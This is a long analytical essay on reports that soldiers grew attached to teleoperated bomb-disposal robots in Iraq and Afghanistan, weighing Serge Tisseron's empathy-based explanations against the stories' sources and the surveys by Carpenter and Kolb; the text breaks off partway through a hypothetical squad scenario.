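# Serge Tisseron on soldiers' attachment to military and bomb-disposal robots

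## What were soldiers reported to do for their bomb-disposal robots?

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American bomb-disposal teams sent small remote-controlled robots up to suspected bombs so that nobody had to walk there. From 2006 on, reporters and authors told stories of soldiers who grew fond of these robots, named them and grieved when a bomb destroyed one. One man supposedly ran through machine-gun fire to retrieve his. Since the early 2010s, the French psychiatrist Serge Tisseron has used these stories as evidence that people become attached even to machines that were not designed to be likeable. Attachment here means an emotional bond with one particular machine, which shows when someone grieves its loss or turns down an identical new one.

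Tisseron, who is also a psychoanalyst, told the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, in *Le psychiatre Serge Tisseron lance l'alerte contre les robots*, that he had studied people's relations with images, then with objects, then empathy between humans, and that humanoid robots would blur the lines between those fields. He founded an institute for the study of human-robot relations in 2013, according to *Le robot, mon ami ?*, April's transcript of a public debate. The Académie des technologies, France's national academy for technology, elected him in March 2016, according to his biography at Université Paris Cité. The biography also lists the first thesis in comic-strip form, in 1975, and his discovery of a family secret of Hergé's from the Tintin albums alone.

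### The machines

Bomb-disposal robots do not look human. The two usual models were the PackBot, made by iRobot (better known for the Roomba vacuum cleaner), and the TALON, made by Foster-Miller. In *Excerpt from the Book*, part of his *Wired for War*, the defence analyst P. W. Singer (2009) described the PackBot as a 42-pound (19 kg) machine about the size of a lawn mower, with cameras, sensors and a four-jointed arm. It rolls on treads like a tank, and extra treads called "flippers" swivel so it can climb stairs or crawl over rubble. The one in Singer's opening scene cost $150,000.

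The TALON is a larger tracked vehicle, also with a camera and an arm. It had been in military service since 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*, and was known for its toughness. The magazine Strange Horizons reported that one fell into a river and then drove onto the bank unharmed, and that another worked for 45 days in the ruins of the World Trade Center without maintenance.

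Both machines were teleoperated. A person steered them from a distance and they could do very little alone, so any courage a robot seemed to show in approaching a bomb was its operator's. Dyer (2010), who ran iRobot's military division, acknowledged in *Innovation Demands Boldness* that the robots of the day needed "constant and detailed control from operators". The operator watched the robot's camera picture on a screen and used a set of hand controls. eWeek's *iRobot Takes Military Bots for a Test Drive* (2012) shows a later version of these controls, which iRobot based on PlayStation and Xbox controllers.

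The military wanted these robots because of roadside bombs. Singer wrote that by 2006 insurgents in Iraq were carrying out about 2,500 such attacks a month, and the bombs had become the leading cause of American casualties. Explosive ordnance disposal (EOD) teams find and disarm the bombs, and in a typical tour a team answered more than 600 calls, about two a day. American forces had no ground robots when they entered Iraq in 2003. They had 150 by the end of 2004 and 2,400 a year later, and projections for the end of 2008 ran as high as 12,000. Thomas Killion, an Army research official, said in The Vindicator's *In Afghanistan, Iraq, robots save American lives* that unmanned systems should go where the Army did not want to risk its soldiers, which meant the robots were expendable.

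### Naming

Soldiers reportedly named their robots, wanted the same machine back after it was destroyed, mourned it, and in one case risked a life for it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these reports than for others.

Naming is the easiest reported behaviour to believe, but it is the weakest evidence of attachment. In early 2006 Edward Ward, an Army colonel in the Pentagon's robotics office, said that soldiers "love" the robots, which The Vindicator's *Robots take on warrior roles* contrasted with the machines' tendency to break down. Armed Forces Journal's *Robots on the battlefield* (2007) mentions names, honorary "promotions" and "Purple Hearts", the medal for troops wounded by the enemy. The journal put the honours in quotation marks, presumably because they were unofficial. The Washington Post reported a more definite case that year, which could be checked because the report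 names the unit. As Strange Horizons retold it, the 737th Ordnance Company had a robot called "Sgt. TALON" and promoted it to staff sergeant.

But crews have named ships, bombers and tanks for about as long as they have had them, and a mock promotion may just be a running joke. Gizmodo Australia reported that soldiers took their robots fishing and let them hold the rod. The writer acknowledged that some would call this laziness but saw it as bonding. It could easily be both, or just boredom. A name suggests attachment when the soldier behaves differently because of it, for instance by caring which robot comes back from the repair shop.

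### Wanting the same machine back

Nearly everything under this heading comes down to one PackBot, Scooby-Doo, which a bomb destroyed in Iraq in 2005.

Colin Angle, iRobot's chief executive, told the robot's story at a technology conference in May 2006. In the Reuters report printed by the NZ Herald, he said that a team had grieved for the robot after 35 successful missions, and that a soldier had begged the repair technicians: "Please fix Scooby Doo because he saved my life." Angle did not claim to have witnessed this. He also had a commercial interest in the story. iRobot had gone public the previous November and won a Navy order for 213 more PackBots in March, and it hoped one day to build a household machine that would stir similar feelings in civilians. Within days the story had begun to change, and in Engadget's *Soldiers bond with bots on battlefield* (2006) the soldier makes his plea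 to iRobot itself.

A year later, Joel Garreau, a Washington Post reporter, spoke to a much better witness, Ted Bogosh, who had run the robot repair shop at Camp Victory, near Baghdad, as a Marine master sergeant. Bioethics Today's *Robots Are a Soldier's Best Friend*, a blog post by Kelly Hills, quotes Garreau's article. Bogosh recalled that an EOD technician walked into the shop with a small box containing the remains of the robot he had named Scooby-Doo. The largest piece was the head, which measured three inches by three by four. Bogosh was there, is identified by name and rank, and had no robots to sell. The technician is anonymous, so we know what he felt only through Bogosh.

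Later versions give the rest of the scene. The shop offered a new robot and the technician refused it. Singer, in his captions to the photographs for *Wired for War*, wrote that the man "wanted Scooby Doo back" and that the loss left the squad very upset. Gizmodo Australia has him "visibly upset". In Live Science's *Real Soldiers Love Their Robot Brethren*, an article of May 2009 that draws on an interview with Singer, he has tears in his eyes and is inconsolable. Singer's comment there was that the man had been through battle and "that machine has saved him time and time again". He also brought in mirror neurons, brain cells that fire when we watch something move, as part of the reason why people read personalities into objects. Gratitude seems to me-

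 or rather, it is the plainer explanation of the two, and it needs no theory of the brain.

The remains went to iRobot's offices, and somebody had kept a tally on one of the components. According to eWeek, it lists 17 improvised bombs, one car bomb and one piece of unexploded ordnance, or 19 in total. Gizmodo Australia also counts 19 successful missions, but eWeek says the robot was destroyed on its 19th. Singer gave 17 missions in The WELL's *P.W. Singer, Wired For War* (2009), an online discussion, perhaps because he counted only the first line of the tally. Nothing on the robot supports Angle's figure of 35. These discrepancies show how loosely people handled the details, though they don't cast doubt on the robot's existence.

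Asking the shop to repair a particular robot was ordinary. The U.S. Army's *Robot repair shop helps keep troops safe* reports that technicians in Baghdad did any repair that took four hours or less and gave the unit its own machine back. Only robots beyond repair were replaced. Stars and Stripes' *Robot mechanics stay busy as machines take a beating* (2008) reports that at a shop in Germany, sometimes only the nameplate was left, and then the soldiers got a new robot. An operator might also have had a practical reason to prefer his own machine, since he knew its quirks. That reason doesn't apply to Scooby-Doo, because a robot rebuilt around a four-inch head would have been new in every part that an operator could feel through the controls. The refusal is therefore the best evidence of attachment in any of these stories, though it comes from only one man.

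### Mourning

Reports of grief beyond Scooby-Doo's team are vaguer. Singer told Live Science that several teams had given their robots promotions and Purple Hearts, and even a military funeral. The article gives no unit, place or date for the funeral, and Gizmodo Australia's later version changed it to "funerals". The idea is plausible, since soldiers also mentioned a funeral to the researcher Julie Carpenter, whom Harper's quotes without naming her. But a funeral for a robot can be sincere, a joke, or a way of letting off steam after a bad day, and we can't tell which from a bare mention.

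Singer's best-known story has the same difficulty. A Navy chief petty officer, whom Singer does not name, lost a PackBot, the most fearless member of his team, to a bomb. That night he wrote a letter of condolence, praising the soldier's bravery and apologising for being unable to change what had happened. Singer reveals that the soldier was a robot only after describing the letter. In *Wired for War* (Singer 2009), he opened a talk at the Carnegie Council with the same scene and again held back that detail. The chief's only quoted remark expresses relief that when a robot dies, at least nobody has to "write a letter to its mother". He may have missed the machine, but he plainly knew the difference between losing it and losing a sailor.

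Garreau's article also describes distress during a test in which a legged robot cleared a minefield by setting off the mines, losing legs as it went. The colonel in charge stopped the exercise because he found it "inhumane". Garreau names his witness, Mark Tilden, the physicist who had built the robot, but Tilden was describing another man's feelings. The colonel couldn't bear to watch, much as a stranger might feel for a limping dog, but this isn't attachment as defined above. He had not worked with this robot or relied on it, as far as the story goes, and he wasn't asking to keep it.

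### Risking one's life

The most dramatic report is also the least well supported. According to Live Science, Singer recounted that an EOD soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot that the enemy had knocked out of action. The article paraphrases Singer and doesn't give the soldier's name, the unit or the date, or explain how he knew about the incident. The distance is probably a rough estimate of 50 metres converted to feet, which makes it look more exact than it is.

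Retellings made the story seem better supported than it was. The Oklahoma Gazette rounded the distance to 160 feet and wrote that Singer "had seen" soldiers grow this attached, whereas Live Science had said only that he recounted the story. Seventeen years later, *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) still repeats the 164 feet, alongside Scooby-Doo, as a sign of how deeply people bond with robots. It argues that soldiers who value a machine above a human life, including their own, defeat much of the purpose of having the machine. The worry is sensible, but one run by an unnamed soldier is weak evidence for it.

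Even if the run happened exactly as told, it wouldn't show that the soldier loved his robot. A PackBot was expensive, and a team without one might have to approach the next bomb on foot. Live Science also reports that insurgents captured robots for their own use, and Singer told his Carnegie audience that they had refitted one and sent it back as a moving bomb. The soldier could have run those 50 metres out of affection, or to keep the robot from being used against him. Live Science's account doesn't indicate which.

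## How does Tisseron explain the attachment?

Tisseron mainly argues that the bond comes from the soldier and not from anything in the robot, so people must be ready to become attached to machines with very little encouragement. He also argues, more narrowly, that a soldier feels obliged to save a robot that he thinks has saved him. The two explanations are in tension, and his account has changed over the years.

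### His texts on the soldiers

His earliest text on the subject seems to be "An assessment of combatant empathy for robots", a chapter for military readers whose full title adds the aim of avoiding inappropriate conduct in combat. It appeared in *Robots on the Battlefield*, published jointly by the US Army's Combat Studies Institute and the French military academy of Saint-Cyr. Tisseron dates the chapter to 2012, but a library catalogue dates the volume to January 2014, and an Army notice announced its release on the 13th of that month. The earlier date may come from *La guerre robotisée* (Danet, Hanon and Boisboissel, 2012), a French collection of papers from a November 2011 conference at Saint-Cyr. The 2014 volume includes chapters from that collection, according to the French defence ministry's digital library, and if Tisseron's was one of them, both dates make sense.

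Tisseron then published a psychology paper with two colleagues in November 2014 (the journal's printed issue is from 2015), a book for the general public in 2015 and a newspaper column in 2018. He discussed the soldiers again, at more length, in a public debate with Laurence Devillers, a Sorbonne professor who studies emotion and speech in human-machine interaction. April dates the debate to July 2018, but it must have taken place in the early summer of 2020, because the host begins by talking about the Covid lockdown and Devillers mentions an international AI partnership that governments had launched in mid-June.

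### Four kinds of empathy

Tisseron, Tordo and Baddoura (2014), in *Testing Empathy with Robots*, set out the model behind his explanation. Frédéric Tordo is a psychoanalyst who works on video games, and Ritta Baddoura studied how people respond to robots. They use the word "empathy" broadly and divide it into four dimensions:

- Auto-empathy is an empathetic relation to oneself. It can pass through a figure that one controls, such as an avatar, the character that represents a player in a game.
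- Direct empathy is imagining what another feels, thinks or is about to do, while remaining aware that the other is not oneself.
- Reciprocal empathy adds the idea that the other can do the same with me, and so can guess my feelings, anticipate my actions and help me if necessary.
- Intersubjective empathy is accepting that the other can show me things about myself that I didn't know.

Each dimension has the same four components: action, emotion, cognition and assistance. Action means putting oneself in another's place to understand or copy their movements. Cognition means having an idea of what is in the other's mind. Assistance is the will to help and protect another, and the authors also discuss the readiness to accept help under this heading. The four dimensions therefore give the sixteen items in the paper's subtitle. This grid helps separate things that the soldiers' stories combine.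 For instance, someone could want to protect a robot without supposing that it thinks.

The paper reports no experiment of its own. It proposes testing the sixteen items later with a questionnaire, and relies for now on other researchers' results. In a brain-imaging study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues (2013), fourteen people watched films of a human or a dinosaur-shaped robot being petted or mistreated. The same emotional regions of the brain responded to both the human and the robot, but the response to mistreatment was stronger when the victim was human. These results make some emotional empathy with robots plausible, but they are little evidence of whether anyone would run under fire for one.

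### A debt to the robot

Tisseron and colleagues discuss the soldiers in only a few sentences of the paper. They write that some soldiers become attached to their robots, and that some are ready to risk their own lives, or their comrades', to help one. They cite Singer, Julie Carpenter's research on EOD personnel, and Tisseron's own chapter. Their explanation is that a soldier who thinks a robot has saved him will be inclined to save it in turn, even at the risk of his life, because "mutual assistance is part of the logic of military actions".

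This combines two items in the grid. The soldier believes the robot came to his aid (reciprocal empathy, assistance), so he wants to protect it (direct empathy, assistance). The paper doesn't state this explicitly, but the model seems to imply it. The soldier only has to see the robot as a party to the exchange. The robot doesn't have to have done anything for his sake, and he doesn't have to believe that it feels pain.

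This explains the case of Scooby-Doo well, since the robot's owner reportedly begged for a repair because it had saved his life. Part of the explanation had already appeared in a 2007 Washington Post article, quoted by Bioethics Today, which observed that these bonds are especially impressive when people credit their robots with saving them. Tisseron and his co-authors added the military duty, which makes gratitude a reason to act.

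But the duty is also the weak part of this explanation. Soldiers help each other under fire partly because each can expect the same from the others, and because a comrade who is left behind may die. A robot has no such expectations, and a workshop can often rebuild it, so soldiers would have to apply the duty where most of the reasons for it are missing. People may well do that, though the paper has no evidence that they do. People can also help a robot for simpler reasons. The paper cites Beran and colleagues (2010), who found that 70% of children helped a robot with its task, though they owed it nothing, when an adult had introduced it positively and given them permission to help.

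If soldiers counted robots among the comrades they must help, one might expect the robots to have some place in the group. *Le comportement du fantassin dans le combat robotisé* (2022), a paper from CREC, the research centre at Saint-Cyr, argues instead that a robot contributes nothing to group spirit and may even weaken it, so the army will have to build a group dynamic between robot operators and the other fighters. This is only a partial check on Tisseron's idea, because the paper deals with infantry and with robots that carry packs or bring supplies, and few people would feel they owed their lives to such a robot. The paper also proposes using these robots to evacuate the wounded, and soldiers who had been carried to safety that way would be a much better test.

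### Who is steering?

A more awkward problem is that the model isn't designed for a PackBot. Tisseron and his co-authors assume that we do not direct a robot, because it "follows its own program" and has some autonomy. When we watch it, then, we aren't watching our own actions, so they expect auto-empathy to work incompletely with robots, or not at all. They compare a robot to an avatar controlled by another player whom we have never met.

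A bomb-disposal operator is in the reverse position, since he steers the machine himself. By the authors' own criteria he should stand much closer to a player with an avatar, and his feeling for the robot should be at least partly auto-empathy. (Oddly, the paper's abstract does speak of "a human directing a robot" when it introduces auto-empathy. The body of the paper then rules this out.)

The mutual-help explanation requires the robot to be another party, so that the soldier can owe it something for saving him. But the machine's controls suggest that it is an extension of his own hands. In that case, he dealt with the bomb himself from a safe distance and has nobody to repay.

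Carpenter's research gives some support to each. *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, Armstrong's news article from Carpenter's university, reports that researchers find some people treat robots like pets or friends, and others treat them "as an extension of themselves". The paper allows for such a mixture, at least with avatars, which can embody the player but can also become someone else for whom the player feels. Its example is a young woman who used the virtual world Second Life and felt the bubbles on her own skin when she put her avatar in a virtual jacuzzi. It compares her to a mother who enjoys her baby's pleasure in the bath. An operator could presumably shift between the two attitudes in the same way, feeling that he is the robot while he works and that he has lost a companion when it blows up.

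Auto-empathy can't fully explain the attachment either. A new PackBot would have extended the technician's hands as well as Scooby-Doo had, yet he is said to have refused one. The teammates who never operated the robot had no actions of their own to watch. If the model is right, operators and teammates should be attached in different ways, which researchers could test.

### The book and its reviewers

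In 2015 Tisseron published *Le Jour où mon robot m'aimera* ("The day my robot loves me"), in which the soldiers have a small part. Vernay (2022), in *Il giorno in cui il mio robot mi amerà*, mentions them as the reason Tisseron was preparing a test of empathy. In the book, Tisseron is more interested in why we are so quick to attribute emotions to robots than in whether robots will one day have real ones. One of his answers is that many of us find relations with other people difficult and disappointing.

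That may be true of someone who lives alone with a companion robot, but it doesn't fit a bomb-disposal team well, because the members rely on one another every day. If anything, the soldiers' stories describe unusually close comrades who added a machine to their group.

Another part of the book, on attachment to objects, fits the soldiers better. According to *Serge Tisseron, Le Jour où mon robot m'aimera. Vers l'empathie artificielle* (Papadoudi-Ros, 2018), Tisseron argues that Western societies have hardly thought about this attachment, whereas in Japan people express it in recognised rituals. He draws on the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott and follows our relations with objects through life, beginning with the comfort blanket that reduces a child's anxiety. He lists four roles that we give to objects: slave, witness to a shared history, accomplice, and partner in emotions. Only the last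 implies reciprocity. A PackBot is a slave in that it goes where its owner won't. It can also be a witness, as Scooby-Doo was, because the tally of missions on one of its parts recorded what the team had been through. On this view, the technician wanted the old robot back for much the same reason that people keep a dead parent's watch, and explaining this requires neither a theory of robots nor a sense of debt to them.

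The reviewers mostly focused on other topics. *Le cri d'alarme d'un psychanalyste*, Christian Delahaye's favourable review in Le Quotidien du Médecin, is about companion robots that pass on their owners' secrets and does not mention the soldiers. Cédric Enjalbert, reviewing the book for Philosophie magazine in September 2015, was more critical. He complained that Tisseron mixes psychological arguments with anecdotes from science and technology that are sometimes insufficiently supported, and that in places he resorts to slippery-slope reasoning. He also credited Tisseron with identifying a danger without giving in to a reactionary fear of machines. Enjalbert did not say which anecdotes he had in mind and may not have meant the soldiers, but his complaint would apply to the more dramatic of their stories.

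### Knowing that it feels nothing

Tisseron (2018) gave a different explanation of the rescues in his column *Le robot doit rester un outil comme un autre*. He warned that people might come to believe that a robot has emotions and can therefore suffer. A user might then risk his own life to spare it damage, although robot parts are easy to replace. In the 2014 paper, the soldier acts because he thinks the robot saved him, and someone could easily hold either belief without the other. The 2018 warning also applies to any user, not just soldiers.

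Tisseron also wrote that Joseph Weizenbaum identified this tendency in the 1960s and that it is called "cognitive dissonance", meaning that we know a machine has no emotions but can't help behaving as if it had some, or even believing it does. The credit is wrong, because the American psychologist Leon Festinger introduced the term in the 1950s. He used it for the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's own conduct, and for the pressure to get rid of the clash. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, wrote ELIZA, an early chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, and noticed that some of its users became attached to it. People usually call this the ELIZA effect. The two ideas are easy to confuse, and the telecoms company Orange describes the ELIZA effect on its research blog as "a perfect example of cognitive dissonance resolution".

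The mistake matters a little more than getting a name wrong, because Festinger's theory predicts that someone who grieves for his robot while knowing that it feels nothing will be uncomfortable and will tend to change either the belief or the behaviour. The Navy chief who wrote a condolence letter for his PackBot apparently changed neither. Perhaps he saw no conflict, since people can miss a thing without believing that it had feelings.

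### From silent machines to talking ones

In the 2020 debate, Tisseron told a general audience that the American general staff had noticed that soldiers in charge of bomb-disposal robots saw them as much more than objects. He said some soldiers became depressed when their robot was damaged. Some wanted military honours for it, and some insisted on having it repaired so that they could get the same machine back, with the same serial number. He didn't say which staff report he meant.

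Devillers interrupted him to say that the machines were "teleoperated objects", not robots. Earlier in the debate she had defined a robot as something that perceives its surroundings, reasons about them and reacts, and a PackBot leaves most of that to its operator. Tisseron accepted the correction, though he remarked that the literature uses "robot" everywhere, and used it to support his argument. Soldiers became attached to these machines even though they had no voice or eyes and looked like a crate on tracks with an arm and a camera.

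His argument, spread over several exchanges, goes roughly like this:

1. Bomb-disposal robots have no face and no voice.
2. Some soldiers became attached to them anyway.
3. So the bond comes from the human side.
4. So people will credit machines that speak with far more than these.

Singer had already combined the first two steps in 2009, when he told Live Science that the systems "aren't designed to promote intimacy" and that bonds formed anyway. His description of the machines is fair, with one reservation. Tisseron mentioned in the debate that, according to the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, people look a machine in the eye even when its eyes are plainly mechanical, and a camera that turns towards things might have a little of that effect. There is good evidence that the attachment happened at least once, but much weaker evidence that it was common.

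The conclusion that the bond comes from the human side is trivially true, because a PackBot has no feelings to contribute. When the host quoted a poet's question about whether inanimate objects have a soul, Tisseron replied that they have the one we give them. The claim is interesting only if it means that people bond with machines whatever the machines are like. The soldiers' case can't show that, because their robots took the blast in place of a person, day after day. Without the bombs, it is far from obvious that anyone would have cried over a PackBot. The 2014 paper was more cautious. It called the soldiers' situation "very specific" and insisted on separating military robots from the civil ones that were its main concern. In the debate, Tisseron went from the soldiers to hospital robots in a couple of minutes without repeating the warning. The two positions could be reconciled if the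 attachment is general and only risking one's life to rescue a robot is specific to the military, but he didn't say so.

The host then asked whether this was any different from being attached to an old car. Tisseron answered that the difference would come when the car began to talk, and Devillers added that a car is a robot. But the soldiers' robots didn't talk either. If speech makes the difference, the soldiers' grief for a PackBot is a strong form of the familiar attachment people have to their cars. The Washington Post had made the same comparison in 2007, noting that people have named their cars for generations. It also mentioned the film *Cast Away*, in which Tom Hanks's character risks his life for a volleyball.

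So the prediction about talking machines needs its own evidence. It also concerns overestimating a machine, which is different from being attached to it. An operator who steers a robot all day knows how little it can do alone and becomes attached to it anyway. Tisseron did have separate reasons for his prediction. He described people who try to catch out their smart speakers with trick questions, find them rather stupid, and look forward to the next model. He also thought that a hospital robot that greets patients by name and asks how they slept would seem much more capable than a ticket machine.

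Devillers had worked with elderly and disabled people who used such systems, and had seen little confusion. In her view, people project feelings onto machines on purpose, much as a child does with a teddy bear or a man with his car, although she agreed that machines that speak can manipulate us. Tisseron made his most convincing argument in reply. He argued that we judge whether something is alive and pursues its own aims separately from whether it belongs among our relationships, so we can include machines in our relationships without mistaking them for living things. In a note added to the transcript, he wrote that the danger is being as familiar with them as with our families, and so not critical enough. His account fits the Navy chief's case far better than the idea that soldiers think robots suffer.

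A more human machine doesn't necessarily create a stronger bond, either. *La relation empathique homme/robot* (2021), an article in the French philosophy journal Implications philosophiques, argues that we empathise easily with robots that don't look like us, and that we can feel repulsion when they look too human. The roboticist Masahiro Mori called this the "uncanny valley". It applies more to humanoid bodies than to voices, though, so it is less relevant to smart speakers, which have no face.

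Later evidence on talking machines is mixed. Kitson (2026), in *Chatbots blurring lines between humans and software, researchers warn*, reports interviews with parents whose children are convinced there is a person inside the computer or phone. Such outright confusion goes further than Tisseron had predicted for people in general, though he had always worried about young children. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of twelve studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that people form meaningful connections with them, but that the studies do not show attachment in the full psychological sense.

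Tisseron now talks mostly about chatbots. In Élucid's *Les IA sont plus dangereuses que les écrans et les réseaux sociaux* (2026), an interview from September, he said that a voice creates the illusion of a human presence, and that we risk becoming as attached to such machines as we do to people, or more so. In a talk that March, he used ELIZA as his example, and Fourcaud's (2026) account, *At Ludoviales, Serge Tisseron warns*, does not mention the soldiers. He still thinks that people tend to see human traits in machines, but he now also blames AI designers for a "deceptive anthropomorphism" meant to keep users hooked. The soldiers' attachment does not support that charge, because nobody designed the PackBot to inspire affection.

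## Does attachment change what soldiers do?

An army has little reason to worry about soldiers' fondness for their robots unless it changes how they use them. The stories combine three separate claims: soldiers personify robots (treat them as persons, for instance by naming them), they feel a loss when a bomb destroys one, and they make worse decisions as a result. Each claim could be true without the next. In the early 2010s, two American doctoral students asked soldiers about these claims and found much more support for the first two than for the third.

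In *The Quiet Professional*, Julie Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 EOD personnel about the robots they used every day. According to Armstrong, they were 22 men and one woman, from every branch of the military.

The other was Michael Kolb, an Army officer who expected soldiers to bond with their robots and combat to strengthen the bond. His *Soldier and Robot Interaction in Combat Environments* (Kolb, 2012) opens with the story of Scooby-Doo and tests the idea with an online questionnaire, which he advertised on the Army's main web portal in September 2011. In all, 815 people opened it, and 78% of those who answered had worked with a robot. Most of these flew drones, and only about 160 mainly used ground robots. Only 57 respondents were Army EOD technicians.

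### Names and characters

Carpenter's interviewees had many names for their robots. A sergeant whom she calls Brady had a TALON named Elly and would coax it with "C'mon honey" while it pulled a bomb apart. Another team slept in its truck five or six nights a week towards the end of its tour, with the robot in the aisle, and the youngest member named the robot Danielle so that he would have a woman to cuddle up to. These may not be the robots' real names, since University of Washington Magazine's *Soldiers robots share a bond researcher says* reports that Carpenter had to change them to protect the soldiers' privacy. Jed, a Navy senior chief, had served on one team that named its robots and another where it "just kind of never came up". The team that named them was younger and liked pranks. So a name may be better evidence of what the team was like than of anyone's feelings for the robot.

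Kolb's figures are consistent with this. Only 34% of the robot users had named their robot (42% for ground robots and 26% for drones), though he had expected a majority. More of his respondents had named a car, truck, boat or weapon. He also cites an earlier study in which 21 of 30 Roomba owners had named their vacuum cleaner. Roombas seem to be named more often than military robots, although the samples are very different.

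Kolb also collected 172 robot names, which don't suggest much tenderness. Only 38 were ordinary human names. The most common, with 26 mentions, was Johnny 5, after the robot in the film *Short Circuit*, which looks rather like a PackBot. One unit flew four drones called War, Famine, Death and Pestilence. Others had a Slow Poke, a Pain-in-the-Ass, a Lawn Dart (presumably named for how it landed) and an SLM, short for Soldier-saving Lawn Mower. Armstrong reports that Carpenter's soldiers never named a robot after an ex, but Kolb's list includes a drone named after a friend's unfaithful ex-wife, as a crude joke about how often it crashed.

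Robot users gave their robots honours less often than names. Six percent had given their robot a rank and 7% a medal or badge. Only 16 people (2.9%) had given a name, a rank, and a medal or badge, and Kolb treated them as the group most likely to have formed a real bond.

Combat did seem to matter. Of the robot users who had come under attack more than five times, 45% had named their robot and 14% had given it a military award. Among those who had never worked with a robot in combat, the figures were 23% and 1%. Kolb took this as modest support for his idea that combat helps bonds form. The difference in awards may mean very little, though, because the most popular ones were the Combat Action Badge and the Purple Heart, which a robot that had never been in combat could not have earned.

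All of Carpenter's interviewees defined a robot as a tool or a machine, but many also gave it the traits of a person or a pet, usually with some humour and knowing that they were doing it. She calls this the "Robot Accommodation Dilemma". Operators have no settled way of treating a tool that does some of a person's work, so they switch between attitudes, sometimes within a sentence. Some saw the robot as a mascot, some as almost a team member, and others as part of themselves. Jed's ideal robot was a "full human avatar" with all his abilities, which fits the idea that an operator's feeling for his robot is partly a feeling for himself.

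Carpenter later said in ISPR's *Our evolving relationships with robots* (2016) that she would also count this extension of the self as a form of attachment. Her use of the word covers much more than grief for one particular machine.

### Losing a robot

Some interviewees did feel a loss. Jed described "a whole rush of feelings" when a bomb destroyed his robot: anger that somebody had blown it up, worry at being one step closer to leaving the truck himself, some melancholy about a robot that had "given its life to save you", and relief that it was the robot and not the team. He ended with "Poor little fella." (In Armstrong's article, Carpenter gives this as "poor little guy" when describing what soldiers would say.) Ben, an Air Force sergeant, also spoke of a sense of loss, but said it came nowhere near seeing a friend wounded.

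Others felt little attachment to their robots. Aaron, an Army sergeant, said that if his team felt anything towards the robot it was "anger and frustration", because it kept losing its radio link and sometimes spun in circles for no obvious reason. Brady, although he coaxed Elly, doubted that he would miss a specific robot, since his team had spares. He was bothered instead by having to learn a new one's quirks. When a bomb destroyed the robot Danielle, the team got another and voted on a name from a list of film stars and musicians. By contrast, the technician whose robot was Scooby-Doo did not want the replacement that the repair shop offered him.

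Humour makes the grief hard to measure. Ben told Carpenter about a friend in Iraq whose robot set off a bomb. The team brought the remains back to base, and the next day a sign stood outside with the friend's name and the words "Why did you kill me? Why?" Carpenter took the sign as the operator's way of joking about his own feelings. It sounds at least as much like teammates teasing him, and Ben didn't say who wrote it. What looks like the same story appears in University of Washington Magazine, but there a soldier who had worked with his robot for a long time put a sign on it reading "why me?" This version is sadder and leaves out the joke at the operator's expense.

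The magazine also quotes an anonymous Reddit commenter, who wrote that soldiers he worked with had given a destroyed MARCBOT, another small bomb-disposal robot, two medals and a burial with a 21-gun salute at Taji. His account is more detailed than Live Science's account of a robot funeral, and he adds that some people were upset about it, which sounds believable. But nobody can question an anonymous commenter, and the magazine places Taji, a base in Iraq, in Tajikistan.

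Kolb asked robot users how they would feel if their robot were destroyed in combat. Among those who used ground robots, 42% said they would be "not sorry at all", 31% slightly sad, 19% moderately sad, and 9% very or extremely sad. When he asked how they would feel if their favourite teammate were wounded, 83% of the same group chose one of the two strongest answers.

He also asked whether they would want a damaged robot repaired or replaced, a question he took from the story of Scooby-Doo. Of the ground-robot users, 63% preferred repair, but their comments suggest practical reasons more than attachment. Several wanted whatever was cheaper for the Army, and an EOD technician wanted "whichever is quicker". To separate affection from convenience, the question would have had to offer a choice between a new robot immediately and the old one a week later.

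These answers also bear on Tisseron's idea of a debt to the robot. More than nine in ten of Kolb's respondents expected that wider use of robots would definitely save soldiers' lives, yet two in five robot users would not be sorry at all to lose theirs. One man wrote that he owed his life to "around 30 different robots" that bombs had hit in his place. Each loss was sad, he added, but "in a way it is a happy event", because nobody on his team had died. Despite this debt, he seems to think the robots' purpose was to be blown up in place of soldiers. One comment can't refute Tisseron, but it shows that gratitude needn't lead to a wish to rescue the robot.

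### Sending the robot in

Carpenter asked her interviewees about the third claim, the one that would worry a commander. They reported that the risk of losing a robot did not affect their decisions. Brady, the most hesitant, answered "yes and no". He explained that he might be reluctant to lose a robot he had used for four months, but would send it if the alternative was a person in a bomb suit.

Carpenter found no cases in which attachment changed soldiers' decisions, but she warned that it might. She told Armstrong that an army wouldn't want someone to hesitate over using a robot because of his feelings for it, and that if you are emotionally attached to something, "it will affect your decision-making". Her interviews don't support that last claim. She was more careful in her dissertation, where she acknowledged that there was less information about effects on decisions and recommended further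 research. PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) nevertheless presented the claim in its headline as her conclusion.

The warning is reasonable, because asking soldiers is a poor way to find out whether attachment changes what they do. Few EOD technicians would tell a researcher that they had put a comrade at risk to spare a machine, and an operator who hesitated for two seconds might not notice. Carpenter's sample was small, and she presents her findings as relationships rather than "empirical certainties".

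Even if someone saw a technician hold a robot back, his reason wouldn't be clear. Wade, who called his robot Fido, looked after it much as one might a dog, keeping it clean, charged and safely stowed, but his reason was that if something happened to the robot, "it was your turn". Another team leader, Jeremy, said that robots sometimes got stuck or lost their connection, and somebody might then have to walk out and fetch them. Soldiers therefore took some risk to recover robots as an ordinary part of the job, which makes the famous run under machine-gun fire a little easier to explain, whether or not it happened.

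Kolb's best-known result concerns the same choice. He reports in his abstract that soldiers showed little or no tendency to bond with their robots, and that in most cases they "would not hesitate" to let a robot be destroyed to save the lives of other service members. The second claim is probably true, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because none of his questions asked about it and he relied on what people wrote in the comment box at the end. In 43 of the 326 comments, respondents insisted that robots were only tools or equipment, and the technician who wanted the quicker repair was "more than willing" to lose his robot rather than a teammate. People who write such comments may not be typical. Kolb also noticed that many respondents had guessed what he was studying, and that some seemed keen to state that robots were not the equals of humans.

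Kolb had a good question available, but oddly he didn't put it to his respondents. His first chapter describes a scenario that someone raised at a presentation he gave in 2010 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A squad must send either its robot or a soldier into a cave full of enemy fighters. The robot, Sergeant Battlebot, has saved several squad members and would take 60 days to replace. Everyone dislikes the soldier, Private Johnson, whose carelessness has endangered the squad, and the Army could replace him within a day.

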